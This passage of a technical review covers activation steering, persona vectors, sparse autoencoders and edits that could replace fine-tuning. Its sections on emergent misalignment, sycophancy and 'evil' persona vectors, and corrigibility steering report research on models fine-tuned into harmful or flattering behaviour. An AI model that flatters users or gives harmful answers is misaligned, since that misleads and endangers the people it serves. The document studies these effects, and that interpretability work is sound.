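Success in this test would not answer Dearnaley's objection, because the edited model would already have learned the tag. One could address the objection by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on the same text without tags and applying the same edits. The two models need to share a starting point, because directions in models trained separately from scratch may not correspond. If the edits worked only in the tagged model, they would be activating mechanisms that only training with tags had created.

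## Experiments that replace fine-tuning with an edit

Researchers can run two tests of whether an edit can replace fine-tuning. They can add the edit to the original model and measure how much of the fine-tuned behaviour appears, and they can reverse the edit in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of that behaviour disappears.

Adding a change to the original model or removing it from the fine-tuned model can mislead if only one of the two is tested. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model flatter its users through two internal changes, A and B. If the flattery requires both, removing A stops it, but adding A to the original model does nothing. If either change is enough, adding A produces flattery, but removing A doesn't stop it because B is still there. An edit may also produce the behaviour through a mechanism that fine-tuning didn't use, in which case reversing the edit in the fine-tuned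 model changes little.

How the researcher reverses the edit matters too. Blocking a direction u of length one deletes everything the model has along u, including what was there before fine-tuning. A more careful method restores the original model's value along u:

h′ = h_FT − ((h_FT − h_base) · u)u.

If u = (1, 0), h_base = (2, 1) and h_FT = (5, 2), then blocking gives (0, 2), while restoring gives (2, 2), which undoes only the change that training made along u.

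### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The simplest candidate for an edit is the average oracle shift between the original and fine-tuned models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured this shift by running both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

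They interpreted each average vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model output whatever token the vector resembles. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests, using the highest strength that left the text coherent. The answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

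Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results for each model to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the model had been trained on. With only five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences managed 39%. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 on only 30% of the models.

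This steering experiment adds more of the shift to a fine-tuned model that already contains it, so it is neither of the two tests. It exaggerates an existing tendency and doesn't show that the original model would respond in the same way.

Minder and colleagues ran the reverse test on three small models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents, restoring the original model's value along the average shift in activations. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary web text better, while the third (Gemma) did slightly worse, by about as much as when the researchers restored values along unrelated directions. The researchers suspect overfitting, because if every training document is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by making text about baking more likely in every context.

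One experiment tested whether the trace is an artefact of narrow data by mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding only 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With the mixing, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller for the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

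The average shift on unrelated text is mostly a side effect of narrow training. Most of this constant shift disappeared in the mixed-data models that still learned the false facts. The facts presumably depend on changes that appear only on relevant text, which an average over unrelated text cannot capture.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the extraction is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model writes some responses that show the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations, so extracting it doesn't involve a fine-tuned model.

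Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning changes a trait, the size of the change correlates strongly with the shift along the trait's vector. The textbook describes how to use this before training to flag examples that are likely to change the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss. The method measures how far the activations on each training example diverge from the base model's along a persona vector. But a correlation is weaker evidence than either of the two tests, because a shift along the vector could track the trait closely and still account for only part of it.

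These directions seem to exist well before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors at successive stages of Apertus-8B's pretraining and added them to the finished chat model. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from earlier stages mostly still worked, but vectors for "evil" extracted before the model had seen 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

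In *preventative steering*, the researcher adds a persona vector to the model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that would teach it the corresponding trait, then removes the vector afterwards. Suppose the data would shift activations 3 units along the vector. If the researcher adds all 3 units, fine-tuning doesn't build the shift into the weights, so once the vector is removed, the trait is as strong as it was before fine-tuning. If the researcher adds only 2 units, the weights learn the remaining 1.

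If a trait consisted entirely of a constant shift along its vector, some steering strength would cancel it completely. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried strengths up to 3 on three models. Fine-tuning without steering raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows what remained with preventative steering at full strength.

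| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 27.9 | 59.8 | 76.4 |
| Hallucination | 94.6 | 77.3 | 70.0 |

Most of the trained trait usually survived. Either the vector captures only part of what the model learns from the data, or steering a single layer at these strengths isn't enough to cancel the trait. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between models may not mean much. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation in the original models. This nearly always brought the traits below 6% without making the text incoherent, but it doesn't show how much of a fine-tuned trait an edit can undo.

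### Emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a tendency called *emergent misalignment*. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one such model. Removing that direction also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data, which suggests that different bad datasets change a model's activations in similar ways.

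Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the shift in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these shifts, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means that two sets span the same space and 0.0008 is expected by chance.

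Adding this structure to the untouched model made it misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the edit, to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. This is an unusually clear positive result for the first test, and computing the edit required no fine-tuned model. But at full strength the edited model gave misaligned answers more often than the fine-tuned model Nadaf used for comparison, and Nadaf did not report a strength at which the two models gave similar answers to the same questions.

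For the other direction, Nadaf blocked the structure throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and blocking a random set of directions of the same size changed nothing. However, the block also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach, so it may have prevented misalignment by preventing most of the learning. Because the block acted during training, it also did not test reversing the edit in a finished model. Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights afterwards all failed. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the structure re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared.

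*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests steering on a model that has already been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two methods of steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, both using a vector from the original model, reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, reversing 41% and 49% of the increase. They also raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above the original model's 56.3%. Steering therefore only partly reversed the misalignment and overcorrected honesty, so it did not restore the original model's behaviour.

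### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

All of these vectors come from averages or differences of recorded activations. Obtaining them requires running a model over some texts, with no gradient descent, so it takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning. The studies that best reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning use trained vectors instead.

Sinii and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer, with the model's weights fixed, using the same reinforcement learning procedure as for full fine-tuning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training rewarded those with the correct answer in a box. The table gives percentage accuracy on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, when training and test problems came from the same benchmark. MATH consists of competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. The last column is the vectors' gain divided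 by the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Full fine-tuning | Vectors only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 92% |
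| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 92% |

Some of these shares are inflated because the starting scores are so low. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested three of the same models on GSM8K with another prompt and a more lenient grader. Without training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% instead of 0.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 45.6% instead of 1.1%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 74.0% instead of 29.3%. Much of the gain from training therefore probably came from learning to finish with a boxed answer. With the higher starting scores, the vectors' share of the GSM8K gain would fall to about 81% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This correction is rough because the two studies set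 up their tests differently.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up on larger and harder tests, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that vectors achieved similar shares of the gain from full fine-tuning. They averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full fine-tuning raised the average from 14.3% to 43.8%, and vectors at every layer raised it to 42.9%, or 97% of the gain. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning raised it from 11.7% to 26.4%, and vectors raised it to 25.8%, or 96% of the gain. A single vector at layer 14 of the Qwen model achieved 87% of the gain.

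The starting scores come from sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If the untrained Llama model always takes the most probable token instead, it scores 21.5%. This change alone produces two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

The vector at the last layer of the Qwen model accounted for about half of the gain, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues left the vector out and added "To" to the end of each problem instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the increase from the vector. One word can't contain a method for solving equations, so the model must already have been able to solve these problems.

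Some trained vectors also work in related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its chat version 94% as much as vectors trained on the chat version itself. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the 7-billion-parameter chat model worse.

### Vectors fitted to a fine-tuned model

The vectors in these experiments were trained on rewards, so they might have reached the same accuracy in a different way from fine-tuning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, came closer to replacing a particular fine-tuned model. They first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then added one constant vector to each edited layer of the original model, fitted so that the edited model's predictions matched the trained model's. They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for mathematics, science, code and instruction following. On most tasks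 the vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning, whether the edited model or the trained one wrote the text used for fitting.

The method worked much less well when the model to be copied had not been trained by reinforcement learning, and in some cases performance collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to how far apart the two models' predictions were before copying. Constant vectors, a LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well when the predictions were already close, but full fine-tuning did best and constant vectors worst when they were further apart.

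They also tested edits at one layer at a time. Constant vectors worked at low and middle layers but poorly near the output, although retraining that one layer or giving it a LoRA still worked there. The training signal was about as strong near the output, so a weak signal doesn't explain the failure. Cai and colleagues then let the strength vary from token to token,

h′ = h + σ(a · h)b,

where σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. This improved results at all four late layers they tried and brought the edited model's probabilities closer to those of the model it was copying. A constant edit with the same number of parameters did not help. At late layers, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the edit acted like a switch. These results fit porby's pointer argument well, because near the output few layers remain to make a constant vector's effect depend on context.

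However, a high score does not show that the vector is the change that training made. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn for a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering science questions, with each set perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every edited layer. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues had less success at two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where neither perpendicular vector performed as well as the original.

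Fitting vectors takes a lot of compute because it requires the fine-tuned model and then further training. Averaging activation shifts takes less, but it recovered less of the gain than fitting did in the image generators that Meral and colleagues tested.

### Steering base models into reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, often checking its work or going back to try another approach. Vectors computed from activations can strengthen or weaken such habits in a model that already has them. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this with habits such as expressing uncertainty. It is harder to produce the habits in a base model, which has had no training in reasoning.

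Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid for this purpose:

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over sentences, to sort its steps into between 5 and 15 categories.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at places where the two models disagree. A small network sets the strength.
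3. During generation, both models run. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model continues with that category's vector added.

The table gives the percentage of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed. The last column covers 1,000 additional MATH problems.

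| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | More MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
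| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | Imitation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | Imitation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | Imitation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | Imitation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

On average, the hybrid closes about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 8% for those trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. The most informative comparison is between the three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. They finish within a percentage point of each other on GSM8K, yet the hybrid closes 94% of the gap for one and about 30% for the other two. On the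 harder problems, though, the share falls to between 49% and 60% for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning.

The content of the vectors matters. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random directions of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. With the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, too few for the vectors to have determined whole answers.

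However, the hybrid is not a practical replacement for training, because it needs the reasoning model at every token to decide whether to steer and how. Anyone who can run the hybrid could simply use the reasoning model. The hybrid is useful as evidence about what the base model can already do.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) suggests why steering can fail after imitation training. The researchers studied backtracking, where the model stops and tries another approach, in the same R1-Distill version of Llama-3.1-8B for which the hybrid recovered nothing. They ran this reasoning model's solutions through both it and the base model. For each model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean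 the same direction).

Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, as measured by how often it wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm". Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength Ward and colleagues tried. So the base model already had the direction, but activity along it led to backtracking only after fine-tuning. Dearnaley's objection covers this case, in which the model lacks the mechanism that an edit would have to activate. The result covers one pair of models and one habit, and Ward and colleagues think several other directions probably contribute to backtracking.

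### Which behaviours an edit recovers

Traits and styles are the easiest behaviours to produce with an edit, and the only ones in these experiments for which vectors computed from activations had a large effect on the original model. The evidence that such a vector reproduces a fine-tuned trait at the right strength is weaker. Nadaf's edit made the trait too strong, and attempts to cancel or reverse a trained trait mostly left much of it in place.

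Edits can also recover much of the gain from fine-tuning on skills that the model already has, often more than 80%, but here the vectors were trained. Like the edits that Adila and colleagues trained, these reduce memory use more than computation, because every training step still requires many graded solutions. In their follow-up, Sinii and colleagues used 16 solutions to each of 128 problems per step.

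The evidence on new knowledge is indirect, because none of these studies taught a model new facts and then tried to reproduce them in the original model with a vector. Minder and colleagues' mixed-data experiment suggests that a computed constant vector would fail, because the facts remained after most of the constant shift had gone. A vector fitted to the facts by gradient descent might still store a few of them, much as a single vector could store a sentence for GPT-2. Adila and colleagues' results on ListOps suggest that complicated rules also need more than a constant vector.

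The division is not very firm, for three reasons. First, what counts as new depends on the model. Vectors could not recover imitated reasoning in the two smallest base models, but they recovered between 12% and 32% of it in the larger ones, perhaps because larger models learned more of the steps in pretraining. Second, the form of the edit matters, as the late layers in Cai and colleagues' experiments show. Third, the kind of behaviour is confounded with the training method. The skills that edits recovered well came mostly from reinforcement learning, while the false facts and the imitated reasoning came from training on text the model had not written. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some of its own answers, so it may change the model less. In that case, the size of the change would matter more than its content. Venhoff and colleagues add that low recovery may partly reflect how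 they trained their vectors.

One could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning three copies of the same model, one on a style, one on a set of invented facts and one on an arbitrary rule. Each copy would be trained with the same method until it reached the same distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If the same kind of edit then recovered the style but not the facts or the rule, content would explain the division. If it recovered all three about equally well, distance from the original model would be the better explanation.

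## Taking a condition apart: which decomposition recovers it

An edit that gradient descent fits to a model's outputs can reproduce a behaviour without showing what the condition behind it consists of. porby's plan needs more than that, because it depends on understanding the parts of old conditions and building new ones from them. A decomposition that supports this plan has to pass three tests:

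- *Reconstruction:* the parts add up to the activation shift, on new texts as well as on the texts that supplied the parts.
- *Behaviour:* adding the parts to the activations of a model without the condition makes it behave as if the condition were there.
- *Meaning:* each part, added alone, changes one thing that a person can name.

A decomposition can reconstruct a condition's shift exactly and still fail the meaning test. Suppose a condition makes answers more polite and shorter. Politeness is the direction (1, 0) and brevity is (0, 1). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) can reconstruct any shift in this plane as well as those two directions can. For example, the shift (3, 1) is twice (1, 1) plus (1, −1). But adding (1, 1) alone makes answers both more polite and shorter, so it fails the meaning test. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*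 (2025) shows that this problem is general. If a method recovers the concepts' directions only up to a linear mixture, each vector it learns can change every concept. Undoing the mixture requires pairs of examples for each concept that differ only in that concept.

### A single average vector

The difference in means is a decomposition with only one part. It reconstructs the average shift but misses how the shift varies between texts. How well it steers also depends on which tokens researchers read the activations from, a choice they often treat as a minor detail.

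Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering method fixed and varied only this source. They steered three chat models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to mention a given thing such as coffee, adopt a persona or style, refuse, or give nonsensical answers. For each source, they built vectors in four or five ways, including the difference in means, and searched the same layers and strengths. An answer succeeded if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The table gives average success rates in percent.

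| Text from which the activations come | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer alone | 21.6 | 19.8 |

Vectors taken from the answers alone worked worst, even though the answers plainly show the behaviour. The best vectors came from the last token before the answer, where the model has read the instruction and is about to follow it. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. The model has finished that task once "small" has appeared after "big", and vectors from texts that included the answer worked far less well than vectors from the token before it. Li and colleagues had found a similar difference between activations that reveal a task and activations that can start it.

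Even the activation just before an answer reflects more than the target behaviour, including the question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the models on the same closing text without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the resulting activations. This "tail subtraction" produces an activation shift. Averages of these shifts succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples and 29% without any subtraction. The corresponding figures were 55%, 35% and 17% on Llama, and 73%, 58% and 41% on Qwen.

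Each score is the best result over many layers and strengths, so the scores are biased upward. The ranking is still a good reason to measure a trained condition's shift on identical text, at tokens where the condition is about to affect what the model writes.

### Translations, rotations and affine maps

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ask what kind of mathematical operation turns a model's activations under one prompt into those under another. They gave each model the same texts or images after each of two prompts, such as one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 1,920 items. At every layer of three language models and three models that also process images, they recorded the activation at the last input token and fitted a single map from all the activations under the first prompt to those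 under the second.

They used five kinds of map. In the table, h is the activation under prompt A, and a and b are fixed vectors.

| Map | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | h + b | Moves every activation by the same vector, like constant steering |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | cQ(h − a) + b | Also rotates or reflects all the activations together and rescales them by one factor |
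| Rigid, axis-wise scaling | DQ(h − a) + b | Rotates, then rescales each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine | M(h − a) + b | Mixes the coordinates in any linear way |
| Non-linear | g(h − a) + b | Applies a small neural network |

The maps are *nested*, meaning each includes the one before it as a special case. Comparing a map with the one before it can therefore show how much the added freedom contributes. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured the share of the squared difference between the two sets of activations that each map removes on new items. In the earlier example, the squared lengths of the shifts (2, −1) and (4, 3) add up to 30. Subtracting the average shift (3, 1) leaves 10, so a translation removes two thirds of the squared difference.

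Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the non-linear map added the least, in about equal amounts. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs in which prompt A was an irrelevant question, the closest case to adding a condition where there was none. Translation dominated most in the early layers, where the squared change was only 0.0001 to 0.01 times the squared size of the activations, compared with 0.1 to 1 in the last layers. The more complex maps contributed mostly in the middle and late layers.

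OPT-2.7B, an older language model, relied less on translation and more on rotation and scaling in its early layers than Llama and Qwen did.

A component can explain much of the variance without mattering for the task. Suppose a model represents four stories in two dimensions. When we prompt the model for the topic, the first coordinate separates work from home by a wide margin, and the second separates joy from anger by a small one. When we prompt it for the emotion, the first margin is small and the second is wide.

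| Story | Topic prompt | Emotion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Joy at work | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Anger at work | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Joy at home | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Anger at home | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Under the topic prompt, "joy at work" is 2 units from "anger at work" and 6 units from "joy at home". Under the emotion prompt, the two distances swap. A translation can't produce this change because it leaves all distances between stories unchanged, so the stories still group by topic. Rotations and reflections also preserve distances, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

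Axis-wise scaling works here by dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the second by 3, but only because each property has its own coordinate. If the later layers expect emotion along the diagonal (1, 1), the map must stretch the activations and then rotate them. The axis-wise map can rotate only before it stretches, whereas an affine map can also rotate afterwards.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then tested whether the maps reproduce the effect of prompt B. They ran a model on new items with prompt A, replaced one layer's activation at the last input token with its mapped version, and let the model answer. They checked whether the new activations grouped the items as prompt B does, and whether the answer addressed prompt B's question and was correct. For comparison, they inserted the real activation from prompt B.

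The affine map was the first to nearly recover the grouping. Axis-wise scaling helped somewhat but fell clearly short, especially in later layers. The non-linear map came closest, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling. Translation alone changed the answers substantially, and each more general map brought them closer to those under prompt B. Since translation regroups nothing at the edited layer, its effect on the answers suggests that later layers do some of the regrouping, which fits porby's pointer argument.

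Affine edits did well on both reconstruction and behaviour in these results, and an affine map is quick to fit because ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, gives it by formula. But for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the matrix M has about 16.8 million entries, while the largest dataset supplied about 1,500 training items, so the data leave much of the matrix undetermined. The maps mostly still worked when Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded prompt B, but they transferred only partly to other datasets, so a map fitted on stories may not capture what the prompt does elsewhere. The experiments also cover only short instructions and edits at one token, not learned embeddings, which are the closest thing to a metatoken.

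The maps fail the meaning test because a large matrix doesn't show which concepts a prompt involves. Prompt Steering Replacement is easier to interpret because, wherever its strength is above zero, it is an affine map that changes activations along only one direction.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a shift

A sparse autoencoder aims for meaning from the start. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of h:

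f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero and keeps most features inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and many of these directions seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder could therefore turn an activation shift into a short list such as "more formal, more medical, less humorous".

The obvious method, feeding the shift itself into the encoder, gives misleading results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) identify two reasons. A simplified example with two features illustrates both. The encoder adds 10 to its measurement of feature A and nothing to its measurement of feature B, then sets negative values to zero.

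| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement without the condition | −10 | 4 |
| Measurement with the condition | −7 | 1 |
| Feature value without the condition | 0 | 4 |
| Feature value with the condition | 3 | 1 |
| Change in the feature value | 3 | −3 |
| Result of encoding the shift directly | 13 | 0 |

For feature A, the encoder has learned to add 10 because ordinary activations all have a component of about −10 in that direction. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component but not the constant that the encoder adds. Most of the 13 comes from that constant and would be there even if the shift were zero. For feature B, the condition reduces the feature's value, but the encoder can't output a negative number, so the feature appears irrelevant.

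Mayne and colleagues found both problems in a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They made the vector from 340 pairs of prompts. The same feature was strongest when they encoded this vector directly, at 95.04, and when they encoded a vector of zeros, at 89.06. The next feature had values of 36.34 and 35.94, respectively. Making the vector longer did not fix this, because scaling doesn't restore the components that subtraction removed.

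Negative changes were also common. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. A negative change can also appear as a positive change in an unrelated feature. One feature, active mainly on the negative prompts, pointed almost opposite to another that was rarely active on either kind. Subtracting the first looks much like adding the second, so the encoder assigned the change to the second.

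These problems may explain two earlier attempts that Mayne and colleagues cite. In one, removing features that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved steering. In the other, task vectors rebuilt from their features did much worse at tasks such as translating from English to Spanish.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations with and without the condition separately, then subtracting the feature values, but they left this method to future work. In the example, it gives the correct changes, 3 and −3. It suits trained conditions well, because one can run the model on the same text with and without the condition. However, the result includes the autoencoder's error twice. If activations have a length of 100, each reconstruction is off by 10 and the condition's shift has a length of 15, the two errors could combine to 20 and exceed the shift. They could also mostly cancel, since the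 text is the same.

### Learning the parts from shifts

Another repair is to train the autoencoder on differences between activations, so that it learns to process shifts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) did this for two contrasts, medical against general answers and unsafe against safe ones. They matched each activation from the first group to the most similar one from the second, subtracted, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had only 16 features, about four of which were active for each difference. Its decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is only a sum of features. A decrease in some property can have its own feature, which avoids the problem with negative values.

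To find out what each feature means, they added it to the model's activations and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed. They kept features that were relevant to the contrast, had the described effect on new instructions and did not overlap. This left between two and seven of the 16 features in each setting. In Qwen2.5-7B, the medical contrast split into cell signalling, treatments and procedures, research findings, and the clinical discussion of diseases.

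Hiramatsu and colleagues then measured how consistent the effects were. They had a judge name the main concept that steering had added to the answer for each of 128 instructions, then calculated how similar these descriptions were. For the medical contrast, the similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means and averaged 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate features. For the other contrast, the features were more consistent on average in three of four settings. In the fourth, the difference in means happened to convey mostly one narrow topic.

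Filtering accounts for part of this improvement, because randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same filtering. The autoencoder still produced more usable directions, and more consistent ones in most settings. This is fairly good evidence that the features are meaningful, but it doesn't show whether the features that passed the filter together steer the model as the whole vector does. A dictionary of 16 features also describes only the contrast it came from, so another condition would need its own dictionary, and the two might share no features.

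*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives up on reconstructing a given vector and looks for a few features that move the model's output distribution towards that of a target dataset. If z is the list of amounts to add, the method minimises

t · z + ½ zᵀQz.

The vector t describes the effect of each feature on its own, and the matrix Q describes how features interact. Two features that each help alone may be redundant or harmful together, so the features with the best individual scores don't always form the best set. The method also uses a second loss, computed on generic text, to exclude combinations that would make the output unstable. It aims at matching the output more directly than reconstructing the shift does, since much of a shift may have no effect on what the model writes.

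### Crosscoders for fine-tuned conditions

With a condition stored in the weights, the two activations come from different models, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one model may not describe the other correctly. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. It reads the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text and computes one shared list of feature values f₁, f₂, and so on. Each feature has two directions, b_i for the original model and c_i for the fine-tuned one. Leaving out constants,

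h_base ≈ Σ f_i b_i and h_FT ≈ Σ f_i c_i,

so the oracle shift is approximately

Σ f_i (c_i − b_i).

This separates what fine-tuning changed from what it left alone. Suppose a crosscoder has found three features:

| Feature | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | None |
| Flattery | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) times its value |
| A new rule | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) times its value |

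On a text where baking has a value of 1, flattery 2 and the new rule 0, the shift is (0, 4). A crosscoder's feature values change with the text, so it can capture changes that appear only on relevant text. Minder and colleagues' experiment with false facts suggests that an average over unrelated text misses these changes.

Turning this decomposition into an edit is harder. The encoder computes the feature values from the fine-tuned model's activation, but the edit is supposed to make that model unnecessary. The edit would have to estimate the values from the original model's activation alone. This may be possible for flattery, which the original model already represents. Dearnaley's objection is strongest for the new rule, because the original model has no direction for it and its activation may contain nothing that indicates when the rule applies.

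The separation can also be misleading. Crosscoder training usually penalises active features in proportion to the combined length of their two directions. This penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero, so a feature that the original model has in a weak form may look entirely new. A researcher therefore needs to add c_i − b_i to the original model and check that the behaviour changes as expected.

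### AxBench

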